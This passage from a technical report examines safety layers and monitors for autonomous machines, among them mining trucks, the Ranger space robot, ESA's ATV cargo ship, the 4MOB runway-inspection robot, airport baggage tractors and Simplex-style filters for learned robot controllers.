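Hitachi installed the system at a working mine and reports that the safety functions worked properly in tests and in operation. This goes well beyond anything reported for LUCIE's safety manager. However, testing the remote stop cannot show whether the trucks meet the Lancaster standard. That would require comparing accident figures for driverless and manned trucks doing similar work.

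### A kit for existing vehicles

SafeAI fits its self-driving system to vehicles that mines and construction companies already own. Its test truck in California operates inside a geofence, a boundary defined by map coordinates, and the system monitors whether the truck keeps to its permitted conditions. As the truck passes a series of tests, the company allows it into more complex parts of the site. A light vehicle and a loader with a driver may also work in the autonomous zone.

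The truck's braking rule shows how much depends on detection. The site's speed limit is 15 miles per hour, or 6.7 metres per second. If the truck begins to brake 20 metres from an obstacle, it has to slow at a minimum rate of:

6.7² / (2 × 20) = 1.1 m/s²

Any delay before the brakes take hold raises that figure. A truck that first detects the obstacle at 40 metres, the near end of the company's specified range, has about three seconds before it must start braking. SafeAI's perception software uses deep learning, so this protection depends on a learned component recognising the obstacle in time.

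Brosque and Halder add independent layers of protection for each serious hazard and examine what happens when individual parts fail. If the onboard computer loses power, for example, the truck must detect the loss and stop immediately. The failed computer cannot send the stop command, so the brakes need another way to receive it. They describe the design process on the company's own test site but give no accident rate to compare with that of manned trucks.

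Machines that are safe individually may still create a hazard together. The SUCCESS project examined this problem in quarries where autonomous haulers work alongside loaders, excavators and crushers. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* describes a method for assessing the safety of each machine and of the behaviour that emerges when the machines interact.

### Limits on an excavator's hydraulics

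Companies have also returned to LUCIE's original task of digging trenches. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes a start-up's kit that turns an existing excavator into a trench-digging robot. The machine can dig fully autonomously or with an operator supervising from the cab, and the kit includes a remote monitoring service. A supervisor can notice a danger that nobody wrote a rule for, but has to react in time to prevent harm.

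Other products restrict the machine directly. Leica Geosystems' *Cultivating on-site safety awareness by leveraging technology* describes a system, developed with Xwatch Safety Solutions, in which users mark three-dimensional zones that the excavator must avoid, such as the space around an overhead cable or a buried pipe. As the machine approaches a zone, the system slows or stops the hydraulics. This resembles the Bristol gate in front of the motors, and in principle it works the same way whether a person or a program is operating the controls.

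A marked zone protects a buried pipe only if the pipe is on the map. Xwatch and another company, RodRadar, have announced a system that intervenes automatically to prevent an excavator from striking buried utilities. According to the announcement, published by Construction Owners, the aim is "Zero-Strike Excavation", and building sites could eventually have to use such systems. The Lancaster team had listed underground collisions among LUCIE's three main hazards, but the machine's laser scanner could not detect them because it swept a plane above the ground.

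## The Ranger satellite-servicing robot and later spacecraft

Engineers at the University of Maryland built Ranger to repair satellites and their parts from the cargo bay of the Space Shuttle, with operators in Houston controlling it by video. The signals had to pass through several relay satellites, which delayed them by 2 to 7 seconds. So the engineers had to assume that nobody could stop the robot in time, whereas someone supervising a trench-digging robot from its cab has a chance of doing so.

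Ranger had two working arms about 2 metres long, whose tips could move at more than 8 metres per second. A third arm carried a camera, and a "positioning leg" anchored the robot to its base. At that speed, a runaway arm would travel 16 metres during the shortest delay, so it would hit something long before anyone in Houston saw it move. In *An Autonomous Software Safety System for a Dexterous Space Robot*, Akin, Atkins and colleagues (2004) give the delay, human reaction time and the complexity of the robot and its workspace as reasons for leaving safety entirely to computers. The group had also ruled out the usual alternatives, since mechanical clutches would not control the hazards and, in *Design and certification of a total computer-based hazard control system*, Akin, Churchill and colleagues (2000) judged a classic fault-tolerant design infeasible for this payload.

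### Three hazards and two causes

The team identified three hazards:

- An arm could damage the shuttle or prevent its safe return, for instance by blocking the cargo bay doors.
- A gripper could let go of a loose part. In orbit the part would float away, and could hit the shuttle or become space debris.
- A tool could push or twist too hard and break something, such as a bolt, and the pieces could do the same damage.

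None of these hazards can happen unless a motor moves. The team traced each hazard back to failures of hardware, computers, communications and operators, and found that all of them led to dangerous movement through either an illegal command or uncommanded motion. An illegal command is an instruction to do something hazardous, which an operator might give by mistake. Uncommanded motion is movement nobody asked for, as when a position sensor fails and the motor keeps turning. Computer faults can cause either.

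This made the problem much smaller, because the safety system only had to detect dangerous motion and stop the motors, and did not need a separate defence for every part that might break. It worked the same way whether the commands came from software or a person. People who tried the robot ranged from its designers to small children, who often triggered the safety system by driving the arms carelessly.

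### Two computers and the safer command

Ranger had two central computers. The main computer controlled the arms and ran safety checks, while the monitor computer mainly ran safety checks. Both sent commands to small processors at the joints, which operated the motors. Each joint processor had three states: "running", in which it moved its motor; "halt", in which it held the motor still; and "safe", in which it could not cause a hazard.

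If the two central computers sent different commands, the joint processor carried out the safer one and reported the disagreement. For example, if a fault made the main computer command "running" while the monitor commanded "safe", the joint went to "safe". Either computer could therefore stop an arm, but both had to agree before it could move. The computers did not have to coordinate their commands with each other, which kept the communications simple.

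In the safe state, three independent inhibits kept every motor from moving. If two failed, the third would still prevent movement, which met the requirement that the system tolerate any two faults. Separate power units could also disconnect the motors and joint processors through relays.

Both central computers ran four checks on the robot's sensor data:

| Check | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| Position | Any part of the robot coming too close to a vulnerable object |
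| Speed | Movement above a fixed limit |
| Release | Letting go of untethered equipment |
| Force | Pushing or twisting hard enough to break a fastener or part |

A disagreement between redundant sensors also put the robot into its safe state, according to a University of Maryland description of the arms.

### Why it measured motion instead of screening commands

The checks used only measurements of what the robot was doing. To screen commands as well, the computers would have had to predict the result of each one for fast, many-jointed arms in a crowded cargo bay. The team feared that this would take computing time from the control loops, which ran to strict deadlines, and could make the arms unstable. The extra code would also have been harder to verify and more likely to fail.

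The robot cannot tell a broken hand controller from an operator deliberately trying to cause damage, so it had to remain safe whatever commands arrived. Basing safety decisions on measurements also let the engineers leave the control stations and the link to them out of the safety verification. However, the system reacted only once an arm was moving, so the arms needed room to stop.

### How far away the arms had to stay

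To work out how much room Ranger needed, the team first divided the objects around it into two groups. "Contactable" objects, including the robot itself and the equipment it worked on, could survive the worst impact Ranger could deliver. "Noncontactable" objects, such as the shuttle and other payloads, could withstand no more than NASA's standard "kick load", an allowance for a spacewalking astronaut accidentally kicking something. Ranger had to keep a minimum distance only from noncontactable objects, so it could still touch the equipment it was there to repair.

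The distance had to be large enough that a runaway arm could not deliver too much energy before it stopped. It depended on the reaction time, the speed, the inertia of the moving parts and how far they drifted after losing power. The worst-case reaction time was 30 milliseconds. At the speed limit the team chose for the arms, the reaction distance is:

0.20 m/s × 0.030 s = 0.006 m, or 6 millimetres

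| | Speed limit | Travel during reaction | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working arms | 20 cm/s | 0.6 cm | 30 cm |
| Positioning leg | 12 cm/s | 0.36 cm | 2.5 cm |

Reaction time accounts for only 2 per cent of the arms' 30-centimetre minimum distance. Most of the rest is drift, because the arms had no brakes and kept moving after the power was off. The leg had brakes and also moved more slowly, but its lower speed explains only a small part of the difference. If both slowed at the same rate, the arms would need about 2.8 times the leg's stopping distance, but their minimum distance was 12 times the leg's.

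The arm would travel only 6 millimetres if its speed stayed steady, but a runaway motor may accelerate it. Ranger's joints could accelerate at 900 degrees per second squared. As a rough estimate, one joint swinging a fully extended 2-metre arm at that rate would raise the tip's speed from 0.2 to about 1.1 metres per second in 30 milliseconds. The tip would travel only about 2 centimetres in that time, but the arm would then have some 30 times as much energy to lose without brakes. Brakes on the arms could have cut the 30 centimetres by much more than a faster computer, which would have saved little at steady speed by reacting sooner.

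The margin was also too small for remote operators to serve as a backup. Even at 20 centimetres per second, a fortieth of its top speed, an arm would travel 40 centimetres during a 2-second delay and use up the entire margin.

### Three runaways in 250 hours

By 2004 the team had operated Ranger for more than 250 hours, mostly in the laboratory. The leg and one arm had also worked underwater for over 40 hours, in a tank that simulates weightlessness. In one demonstration, Ranger hung 7.5 metres above the floor on the end of another robot while a remote operator used it to remove and insert a mock-up of a Hubble Space Telescope component more than 25 times.

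The team recorded three runaways:

| Cause | What happened | What the flight version would have done |
|---|---|---|
| A damaged joint position sensor | The system missed the damage because an operator had disabled a safety check | Its software does not allow this |
| A defect in the specification | The control station set the wrong limit on an input, and the hand controller then caused a large movement | Allowed the movement, unless the arm crossed a workspace boundary |
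| A poor power supply to a joint processor | The processor stayed in reset and could not stop its motors | Detected the silent processor and cut the motor power in under 30 milliseconds |

The team argues that the safety system did not really fail when the specification defect caused a large movement, because the arm was far from any boundary and the system intervenes only when a hazard is possible. That rule suits a system meant to protect the shuttle, but it would be a poor one for a workshop where someone might be standing inside the boundary.

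The runaways caused by the damaged sensor and the power supply are weak evidence against the flight design because they happened on incomplete versions of the robot, one with a check disabled and the other without working power units. The trouble-free hours don't strongly support the design either, because the team did not spend all of them testing the complete system. The safety case depended more on analysis, in which Akin and colleagues used fault trees to estimate the probability of each hazard and find the combinations of failures that contributed most to it.

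### Were the two computers independent?

Choosing the safer of two commands helps only if at least one computer gives a correct command. The main and monitor computers ran independently developed software for the position check, but identical code for the speed, release and force checks.

The team claimed that the two computers were independent because they used different data. Each joint had three position sensors that used different technologies, and the two computers read different sensors. The engineers acknowledged a long dispute over whether separately written programs fail independently, but considered the different data sufficient to rule out simultaneous failures.

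This is convincing for a broken sensor. Having two computers also helps if radiation disrupts one of them, but not if the shared code or its specification contains an error. Suppose a programmer had entered the speed limit as 200 centimetres per second instead of 20. Both computers would measure the speed correctly, compare it with the same wrong limit and command "running". The joint processor would choose the safer of two identical commands, and the arm would keep moving.

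The independently written position check would still respond at the boundary, but its 30-centimetre margin is based on a maximum arm speed of 20 centimetres per second. At ten times that speed, the reaction distance alone would be 6 centimetres, and the arm would drift much farther. A fault in the duplicated speed check could therefore also defeat the position check. The argument from different position data is weaker still for the force check, since the position of a joint does not directly show how hard a tool is pushing.

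Mistakes of this kind happen. A wrong limit in a specification had already caused a runaway for the Maryland team, although that limit was in the control station, not in the safety checks. On Orbital Express, an American satellite-servicing demonstration in 2007, a sign error in the attitude control system turned the joined spacecraft away from the Sun soon after they reached orbit. Henshaw, Glassner and colleagues (2022), in *Grappling Spacecraft*, report that the mission nearly ended because of this error, and again because of a computer that failed intermittently and restarted during a close approach. The operators recovered from both problems, and the mission later refuelled a satellite and replaced some of its parts.

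### Certified, but never launched

Ranger's safety software was the first system NASA certified under its rules for computer control of hazardous payloads. The process included inspecting all the safety-critical code and testing individual units, their integration and the whole system. Previously, NASA had traditionally required a human or mechanical element to control such hazards.

Ranger never flew, which University of Maryland's *Ranger* attributes to the lack of flight opportunities after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. The robot became a laboratory system and accumulated thousands of hours of testing on land and underwater. A later upgrade programme aimed to replace as much of its custom software as possible with open-source software. The certification covered the original software, so it would not automatically apply to the replacement.

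The design method outlasted the shuttle mission. *An approach to designing software safety systems for rehabilitation robots* (Roderick and Carignan, 2005) uses the same combination of hazard analysis and fault trees as the basis for making a shoulder exoskeleton safer.

### Europe's cargo ship and its escape system

Cutting the motor power eventually stops a robot arm, but a spacecraft without power keeps drifting on its current course. The European Space Agency's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV) was a 20.7-tonne cargo ship that docked automatically with the International Space Station. Its safety layer therefore had to be able to fly the ship away from the station.

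ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes this layer, the Monitoring and Safing Unit. The main computer, which consisted of three identical machines checking each other, flew the mission. The safing unit monitored it and compared the ship's position with data prepared in advance. If the unit detected a critical failure or an unsafe approach, it disconnected the normal control system, fired thrusters to move the ship away and then turned the solar panels towards the Sun. Ground controllers or the station's crew could also trigger the escape.

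ATV's safety layer was much more separate than Ranger's. It had its own computers, software, batteries, trajectory sensors and thrusters, and shared only the propellant with the main system. It ran 15,000 lines of code, compared with about half a million in the main computer. ESA kept it small so that engineers could test it thoroughly. A separate company repeated much of the testing, and some tests were meant only to make the software fail.

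Some common-cause failures remained possible. A loss of propellant could disable both the normal thrusters and the escape. The unit's two computers were identical, with one ready to take over from the other, so a software error could affect both, as on Ranger.

The link between the laser sensors for the final approach was less obvious. De Pasquale, in *Atv Jules Verne*, explains that the ship steered with one type of sensor while a separate monitoring function used another at a different wavelength. Both measured light from reflectors on the station, so dirty reflectors could in principle degrade both. *ATV GNC flight performance and lessons learned* (2018) lists contamination of the reflector pattern among the flights' unforeseen conditions and discusses how the operators resolved them.

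ESA tested the escape in orbit before allowing the first ship, Jules Verne, near the station. On 14 March 2008, controllers shut down its normal control systems, and the safing unit carried out the whole manoeuvre. ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Manoeuvre* (2008) reports that the thrusters fired for 200 seconds. De Pasquale gives the resulting change in speed as about 5.5 metres per second. The test carried some risk, because controllers would have found it very difficult to recover the ship if something had gone wrong in this minimal mode.

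Later that month, the ship practised two approaches, first to 3.5 kilometres and then to 11 metres from the docking port. It had to demonstrate each safety function before relying on it closer to the station. It docked on 3 April without needing to escape. Four more ATVs followed, and the last docked in August 2014.

This is far stronger evidence than exists for Ranger or the excavator LUCIE, because the safety layer controlled the real vehicle in its real surroundings. But the escape test was planned and took place well away from the station, so it showed that the unit could fly the ship to safety but not whether it would recognise a dangerous approach in time.

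### An abort plan for catching a tumbling satellite

Docking with the station was easier in one respect than catching a dead satellite, because the station had reflectors for the ship's sensors and did not tumble. ESA's e.Deorbit concept was a spacecraft that would catch Envisat, a defunct 8-tonne satellite, with a 4.2-metre robot arm and bring it down. The spacecraft would have to match Envisat's rotation, which the designers assumed could reach 5 degrees per second. If the spacecraft's engines cut out during the capture, it could collide with Envisat about 7 seconds later.

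In *Definition of an Automated Vehicle with Autonomous Fail-Safe Reaction Behavior*, Estable, Telaar and colleagues respond by giving the spacecraft very little freedom. It would follow a programme that engineers had prepared and checked on the ground, making small corrections based on its sensor measurements. The only major decision it could make alone would be to abort. A monitoring system with its own sensors would compare the spacecraft's behaviour with limits for each phase, and could stop the approach, retract the arm or fly the spacecraft away.

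Satellites normally respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode, in which they do little more than stay powered and wait for instructions. Doing so next to a tumbling satellite could cause a collision. Telaar, Ahrns and colleagues (2017), in *GNC architecture for the e.Deorbit mission*, therefore require the spacecraft to fly clear before entering safe mode. The right escape depends on its position, speed and orientation relative to Envisat, so the software would recalculate it in every control cycle. The arm's retreat would combine paths prepared on the ground, much like the library of emergency trajectories that Masson describes for the helicopter.

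An abort also uses propellant. The budget allowed for two capture attempts, including an escape, so a monitor that aborted too readily could end the mission even without a collision.

The monitoring system also had to detect when the main navigation sensor was wrong. This sensor, a laser scanner, estimated Envisat's position and orientation by matching its measurements to a model of the satellite. The monitor would draw the outline Envisat should have given this estimate and compare it with the edges in a camera image. In a simulation, the team suddenly rotated the laser's estimate by 180 degrees, and the mismatch rose sharply. If the estimate froze instead, the mismatch grew more slowly but still exceeded the alarm threshold.

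The camera's measurements are independent, but the comparison also relies on a model of Envisat. If a panel had bent or broken off, both methods could be wrong. The plan included flying around the satellite first to inspect it and update the model if necessary. These results come from a design study and simulations, so they provide no evidence about an abort beside a real tumbling satellite.

### A servicing robot on its way to work

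The closest successor to Ranger's original mission, Northrop Grumman's Mission Robotic Vehicle, is now in space. It lifted off from Cape Canaveral on 21 July 2026 (NASA, 2026). The Naval Research Laboratory developed its two robot arms under the US programme Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites (RSGS), with funding from the defence research agency DARPA.

Most satellites were not designed to be handled. Henshaw and colleagues describe thin booms that a robot's grip could break and thermal blankets that tear easily. The arms will therefore usually hold a satellite by the strong ring that attached it to its rocket. An estimated three-quarters of satellites have such a ring, but it may protrude only a few centimetres, and on one common design a blanket covers it after launch.

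In *Space Robots Prepare to Grapple and Repair Satellites in Orbit*, published in Communications of the ACM, William Vincent, who managed the programme at the Naval Research Laboratory, explains that the software combines the measured position and orientation of the two spacecraft with models of both to keep them from colliding. Because of the signal delay, the robot performs the final grapple without direct control from Earth. Operators check all its systems before giving permission and then monitor the grapple in near-real time. When the tool touches the satellite, force sensors in the arm detect the contact and the software adjusts the movement to keep the forces low.

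The robot also approaches at a relative speed below 1 centimetre per second. During a 2-second delay like Ranger's, it would move less than 2 centimetres, compared with 40 centimetres at Ranger's speed limit. The slow approach gives people on the ground a more useful role, though they still could not prevent a collision in the last few millimetres.

Vincent describes collision avoidance as part of the robotic payload's own algorithms and mentions no separate computer and thrusters like those of ATV. It is therefore unclear how well collision avoidance would work after a fault in the arm's control software. Collision avoidance also depends on an accurate model of the customer's satellite, which may have spent years in orbit. The machine vision does not use machine learning, and the laboratory tested it on real images under different lighting and temperatures. Engineers also practised grappling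 sleds that floated on air bearings, and the arms are strong enough to be tested in Earth's gravity.

As of December 2026, the Mission Robotic Vehicle has not yet serviced a satellite. The trip to its working orbit takes a year, according to Brown's *The Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on July 21 with two seven-jointed arms* (2026). On that schedule, the arms will not handle a customer's satellite before mid-2027. The vehicle's first jobs will include attaching propulsion pods to satellites owned by Optus and SES, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission* (2026). Each pod could extend a satellite's life by up to eight years.

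## The airport runway-light robot and its safety rules

Ranger's operators in Houston had video of the arms they controlled, but the person supervising 4MOB, a prototype robot for inspecting runway lights, has no direct view of the machine. The supervisor works at night from the end of the runway, using a digital tablet.

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that airports measure the brightness of their runway lights every month with a certified device. If the lights fall short of the organization's requirements, the airfield cannot open to traffic. Technicians typically do this work between 1 and 4 in the morning, and the repeated glare in the dark can strain their eyes. The French company Sterela developed 4MOB, a four-wheel-drive robot, to take over the job. Its certified light sensor is mounted on a support that sticks out to one side. The robot drives along a row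 of lamps at up to 1.4 metres per second while the sensor passes 15 to 20 centimetres above them, so it must work very close to the lamps without hitting them.

### Ten hazards, four of them for the safety layer

Masson and her colleagues in Toulouse analysed the robot with Guiochet's combination of guide words and task diagrams. They described five uses of the robot, with 47 messages and 24 conditions, and applied the guide words to these to generate 1,623 possible deviations. They found a meaningful interpretation for 226 deviations, of which 97 could cause some harm, and grouped those 97 into ten hazards.

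One of the messages is the operator's command to load a map. Under the guide words "other than", the operator loads the wrong map, and the robot may then plan a route through a prohibited area. The team recommended marking prohibited areas on the ground, so that the robot could detect them even with the wrong map, and monitoring the robot's distance from them.

The safety layer could deal with only four of the ten hazards:

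| Protection | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Operating rules | Runway open to planes; battery too low; lights not checked correctly; operator unavailable; robot falls during loading or unloading |
| Mechanical design | Debris left on the runway |
| Safety layer | Dangerous speed; no way to clear the runway; movement in a prohibited zone; collision with an obstacle |

The control tower therefore has to prevent the worst accident on the list, a plane landing on a runway where the robot is working, by confirming that nothing else will use the runway.

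If a plane has to make an emergency landing, the robot must be off the runway. The original plan was for 4MOB to drive itself off, but the analysis showed that nobody could rely on this without certifying its navigation, battery, sensors and motors. The robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power halfway. The team proposed a simpler plan: the robot reliably reports its position, and the operator fetches it.

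This works only while the radio link is working, so the computed rule stops the robot as soon as communication fails. The last reported position then stays roughly correct, whereas a robot that kept driving at full speed for another minute could be 84 metres away from it.

LAAS-CNRS's *The 4mob Robot, a Case Study from Sterela* lists five safety invariants for the machine:

- It must not collide with a fixed or moving obstacle.
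- It must not fall.
- It must not enter a prohibited zone.
- It must not travel a long distance if communication with the operator is broken.
- It must not exceed a certain speed.

Masson's thesis has only four. It leaves falls during loading and unloading to the operating rules, and its communication rule is stricter, because the robot may not move without a working link. The speed limit needs only a simple rule to brake in the warning range, but the prohibited zones and the obstacles were harder to handle.

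### The prohibited zone and the robot that cannot leave

The model for the prohibited zone divides the robot's distance from the zone into three ranges and its speed into two. It has one intervention, a full stop. The only safe strategy is this:

| | Far from the zone | Close to the zone | Inside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stopped | No restriction | Full stop | Catastrophic |
| Robot moving | No restriction | Full stop | Catastrophic |

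The model needs the robot's speed as well as its distance from the zone, because a robot at a constant distance could be driving parallel to the boundary. A further constraint links the two quantities by requiring that if the robot is stopped now and at the next step, its distance stays the same. Like the brakes in the speed rule, the full stop is certain to work only if the robot has just entered the warning range, here by crossing from "far" to "close".

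SMOF, the Toulouse program that computes safety rules, at first found no acceptable strategy. Once the robot has stopped close to the zone, it has to move to get away, but the rule forbids it to move while it is close. The strategy leaves no path back to "far from the zone", so it fails universal permissiveness.

The team therefore required only simple permissiveness. SMOF then accepted the strategy, but after every such stop a person has to move the robot to a permitted area and restart it.

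Masson later tried a more precise requirement, under which the robot only had to remain able to move and to stop. This failed too, because her diagnosis program showed that once the robot has fully stopped near the zone, it cannot reach any state where it moves. She accepted this limitation, arguing that a task controller that brings the robot so close to a forbidden area probably has a fault. That is a good reason to stop, though someone must then go out onto a dark runway each time. Letting the robot back away would avoid the trip, but the team had ruled out reversing because the robot does not monitor the area behind it.

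The rule also relies on a correct distance, which the robot calculates from its own position and the stored positions of the zones. If the operator loaded the wrong map and the task controller and safety layer both used it, the error would affect both. The markings on the ground protect against this common-cause failure only if the safety layer can detect them.

### Telling a lamp from a person

4MOB originally had two laser scanners low on its platform, each covering more than 180 degrees. They could detect a lamp or a person's legs but could not tell how tall the object was, so the only safe rule would have been to keep the light sensor away from every object, including the lamps it had to measure.

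To solve this, the team mounted a third scanner higher up on the sensor's support. If a low scanner detects something and the high one doesn't, the object is at most about 20 centimetres tall and can pass under the light sensor. If both detect it, the robot has to treat it as a possible person.

The first model represented a single obstacle as a point on a grid around the robot. A collision counted as catastrophic only if the robot was moving, since an operator may walk up to a parked robot and touch it. When a full stop was the only intervention, the robot was safe but useless, because a lamp beside the platform is one step away from a collision and the robot would stop at every lamp.

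The robot therefore needed a second intervention, which prevents it from steering further to the right, where the lamps are. This protects only stationary objects, so the team used it only for low obstacles, which they assumed never move. That assumption is reasonable for lamps but not for small animals. It took several rounds of discussion to find an intervention that was safe and that Sterela's engineers could build to a high standard of reliability.

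A single point cannot represent a long wall, or two obstacles at once. In the second model, the team divided the robot's surroundings into five zones, any number of which could be occupied:

| Zone | Only low obstacles | Tall obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| In front and to the left | Full stop (the robot cannot judge height here) | Full stop |
| Front right of the platform | No steering to the right | Full stop |
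| Right side of the platform, around the sensor support | No steering to the right | Full stop |
| Further to the right | No restriction | Full stop |
| The platform itself (contact) | Full stop | Full stop |

The safety layer intervenes the whole time the robot is measuring lamps, because each lamp counts as an obstacle. Sometimes it has to intervene for a person and a lamp at once. If a person appears on the left while a lamp is at the front right, the robot has to stop without steering towards the lamp, which may be closer than the robot's braking distance.

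The engineers set the size of the zones by assuming that a pedestrian might approach at 5 kilometres per hour. This is about 1.4 metres per second, the same as the robot's top speed, so the gap between them can shrink by 2.8 metres every second. This rule is more realistic than the separation rule from Bristol, which left out the person's movement. But it allows only for pedestrians, because an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway. If someone broke that rule and drove towards the robot at 30 kilometres per hour, the margin would be much too small.

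The comparison between scanners would also fail if the high scanner stopped working and reported nothing. A person at the front right would then look like a lamp, and the robot would stop steering to the right but keep driving. As in the printed obstacle rule from Bristol, a missing reading would count as permission to drive. The safety layer would need a separate check that the high scanner is working.

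### What the team had to solve by hand

The zone model has 94 warning states, compared with 16 for the grid, and neither version of SMOF's search found a strategy for it. The team therefore rewrote the grid model's strategy by hand for the five zones. The model checker confirmed that the rewritten strategy was safe and that the robot could always return to every harmless state, so a valid strategy did exist. The fast search tends to miss strategies that use interventions that depend on what happened one step earlier, such as the full stop.

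The same full stop leaves the robot stuck near a prohibited zone but not near an obstacle, because the model allows tall obstacles to leave while the robot waits. A person will usually walk away, but a real robot could still get stuck in front of a signpost.

The zones also made the movement of obstacles harder to describe. On the grid, an obstacle could move only one square at a time, so it always came close before it touched the robot. With separate zones, the model allowed an obstacle to appear suddenly against the platform. The team had to add constraints, for example that an obstacle cannot reach the zone at the platform if that zone and all its neighbours were empty one step earlier. Other constraints stopped low obstacles from appearing or disappearing while the robot stands still, which required adding memory to the model. The proof depends on each of these constraints, and a wrong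 one could make it miss a real route to a collision.

When SMOF found no strategy, its output did not show why. To narrow down the cause, the team removed the permissiveness requirements and ran the search again. If this search found a strategy, the robot could be made safe, and either the requirements were too strict or the interventions were too restrictive.

Even a successful result could be hard to use. For the grid model, the program listed 16 numbered warning states and assigned the full stop to 14 of them. The team worked out by hand that this meant "stop if a tall obstacle is close". A reviewer can question that sentence much more easily than a list of 14 numbers, so Masson considered automatic simplification very useful, if not absolutely necessary.

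### Checking the rules against each other

Masson illustrates the risk of conflicting rules with a self-driving car. One rule makes the car brake when it gets too close to the car in front, and another makes it speed up when the car behind gets too close. In dense traffic, both rules can apply at once.

The team looked for such conflicts in 4MOB by merging the separate models, which required matching up quantities that several of them shared. The speed rule divides speed into three ranges, while the obstacle rule only distinguishes between stopped and moving. The merged model therefore has four values for speed: stopped, normal, close to the limit and too fast. An intervention triggered by one rule also takes effect in every other model that includes that intervention, so the full stop for an obstacle also stops the robot in the model of the prohibited zone.

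For each pair of incompatible interventions *A* and *B*, the model checker then tests this formula:

AG ¬(*A* ∧ *B*)

In other words, *A* and *B* must never be active at the same time.

The check found no conflicts among the rules for the four invariants. This was not a demanding test of the method, because the interventions described for 4MOB only brake, stop or restrict steering, and a robot can do all of these at once. The abandoned plan for clearing the runway would have been a harder test, because the robot would have had to drive away in an emergency while a nearby obstacle or prohibited zone required it to stay still.

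### How much of this ran on the robot

The team applied SMOF early enough for Sterela to revise the design, and the analysis led to a new evacuation plan and the addition of the third scanner. Masson writes that the steering restriction had to be developed and implemented in the actual system. Sterela calculated the real warning distance for obstacles. *Case Study Report* (Masson, Guiochet and Waeselynck, 2016) describes the rules as "implemented on the safety monitor", which suggests that the team at least intended to run them on the machine.

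The published results concern the design of the rules. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* (Masson, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017) presents the specification of the safety layer, from the hazard analysis to the computed rules. LAAS-CNRS offers seven of the models for download, with an analysis of their consistency. Masson's account of the case study ends with the consistency check and gives no stopping distances or number of interventions from a runway. The case is good evidence that engineers can apply the method to the requirements of a real machine, but it does not show how often the finished robot would stop unnecessarily or whether it would stop in time.

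A related project, OSMOSIS, provides a simulation of the same light-inspection mission. According to its undated description, no robot was then authorised to work at airports, for safety reasons.

### Driverless vehicles at airports in 2025 and 2026

Since then, several airports have put driverless vehicles into service, mostly to carry baggage. Pack (2026) reports in *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors in airside baggage operations* that two tractors at Singapore's Changi Airport now carry bags between terminals with nobody on board, after nearly a year of trials and more than 5,000 test trips. According to Airport Industry-News' *Changi Airport deploys autonomous tractors for airside automation*, an operator in a control centre supervises the tractors and can intervene, and the airport planned to add six more tractors later in 2026.

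A representative of Hong Kong's airport told International Airport Review that the airport had expanded from one automated vehicle to around 70 and expected to have 100 by the end of the year. The vehicles operate at Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within a defined area without relying on a person to take over.

Dubai's Al Maktoum airport began more cautiously in 2025. Gulf News' *Dubai airport trials self-driving baggage tractors* describes a fleet of six tractors, which the ground-handling company dnata also uses to test different ways of working. Dubai Media Office's *dnata rolls out autonomous vehicles in airport operations* says the tractors follow fixed routes at up to 15 kilometres per hour and would start at Level 3, with some human oversight, before moving to Level 4 in early 2026.

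At that speed, a tractor travels about 4.2 metres per second, three times as fast as 4MOB. If both braked equally hard, the tractor would need nine times the distance to stop, even before allowing for the weight of up to four baggage containers. It would cover more than 4 metres for every second a remote operator took to notice a problem and react. Remote supervision can therefore help a stuck tractor, but it does little to protect someone who steps out in front of a moving one.

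In an earlier trial, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport kept a safety operator in the vehicle who could stop it independently of the driving software. Airports that remove the operator need another independent way to stop the vehicle. Changi's tractors each have more than ten sensors and cameras, so one broken sensor is less likely to hide an obstacle. But we can't tell from the sensor count whether the tractors have a separate safety layer or whether a single computer handles both driving and protection.

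Airports also lack an agreed safety standard for these vehicles. EasyMile's *Airport autonomous tow tractor adoption is ready for take off* acknowledges that the industry is still debating how safe an autonomous airport vehicle has to be. EasyMile supplies driving software for such tractors, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. Inside the terminals, people already seem to take robots' safety for granted. Intertek's *Sweeping robot* (2026), a testing company's account of a cleaning robot at Zurich Airport, notes that no passenger stopped to look at it or seemed concerned.

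Little information about accidents is public. *TractEasy (TLD + EasyMile) Autonomous Baggage Tractor*, a privately compiled report, lists no accidents for the one tractor it covers at Toulouse-Blagnac, which has operated with nobody on board since November 2023. One vehicle is too few to establish an accident rate. Changi's test programme was larger, but even 5,000 trips without an accident would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below about one in 1,700 trips. A busy fleet could make 1,700 trips within weeks.

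The manufacturer Belrobotics gives more detailed figures for a robot mower it tested at an airport. The mower has proximity sensors to prevent collisions, and a physical barrier provides further protection. The first test produced 23 alerts in 562 hours, or about one a day. After changes to the grounds and the software, there were two alerts in 1,115 hours. These were alerts rather than accidents, and part of the improvement came from adapting the airport's grass to the robot.

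## Filters that check a learned controller's commands

A robot arm at a kitchen table gets a new instruction every few minutes, and nobody rearranges the table to suit each one. The task controllers of such arms are increasingly vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", into motion. These models learn mostly from recordings of people steering a robot through tasks. If a glass stands where there was none in the recordings, the arm may knock it over on the way to the sponge and still complete the task.

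A safety filter between the model and the motors can switch the robot to a simpler controller, block an action, or change the command slightly. All three depend on a boundary between states in which the robot can still avoid harm and states in which it cannot.

### Switching to a controller that engineers trust

Switching is older than today's learned controllers. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, a design that lets factories change control software without stopping production. In one example, a research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last code change had brought the process down and cost thousands of dollars.

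The standard precaution was to run the same software on several computers and follow the majority. This made upgrades harder. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted the upgraded ones and the upgrade had no effect. If they upgraded the majority and the new version had a bug, the whole system failed.

Simplex instead lets two different programs control the same machine, as long as both meet its safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to the oxygen mask in an aircraft, which works differently from a pressurised cabin but also keeps the passengers alive. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Sha's 2001 version as a switch between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

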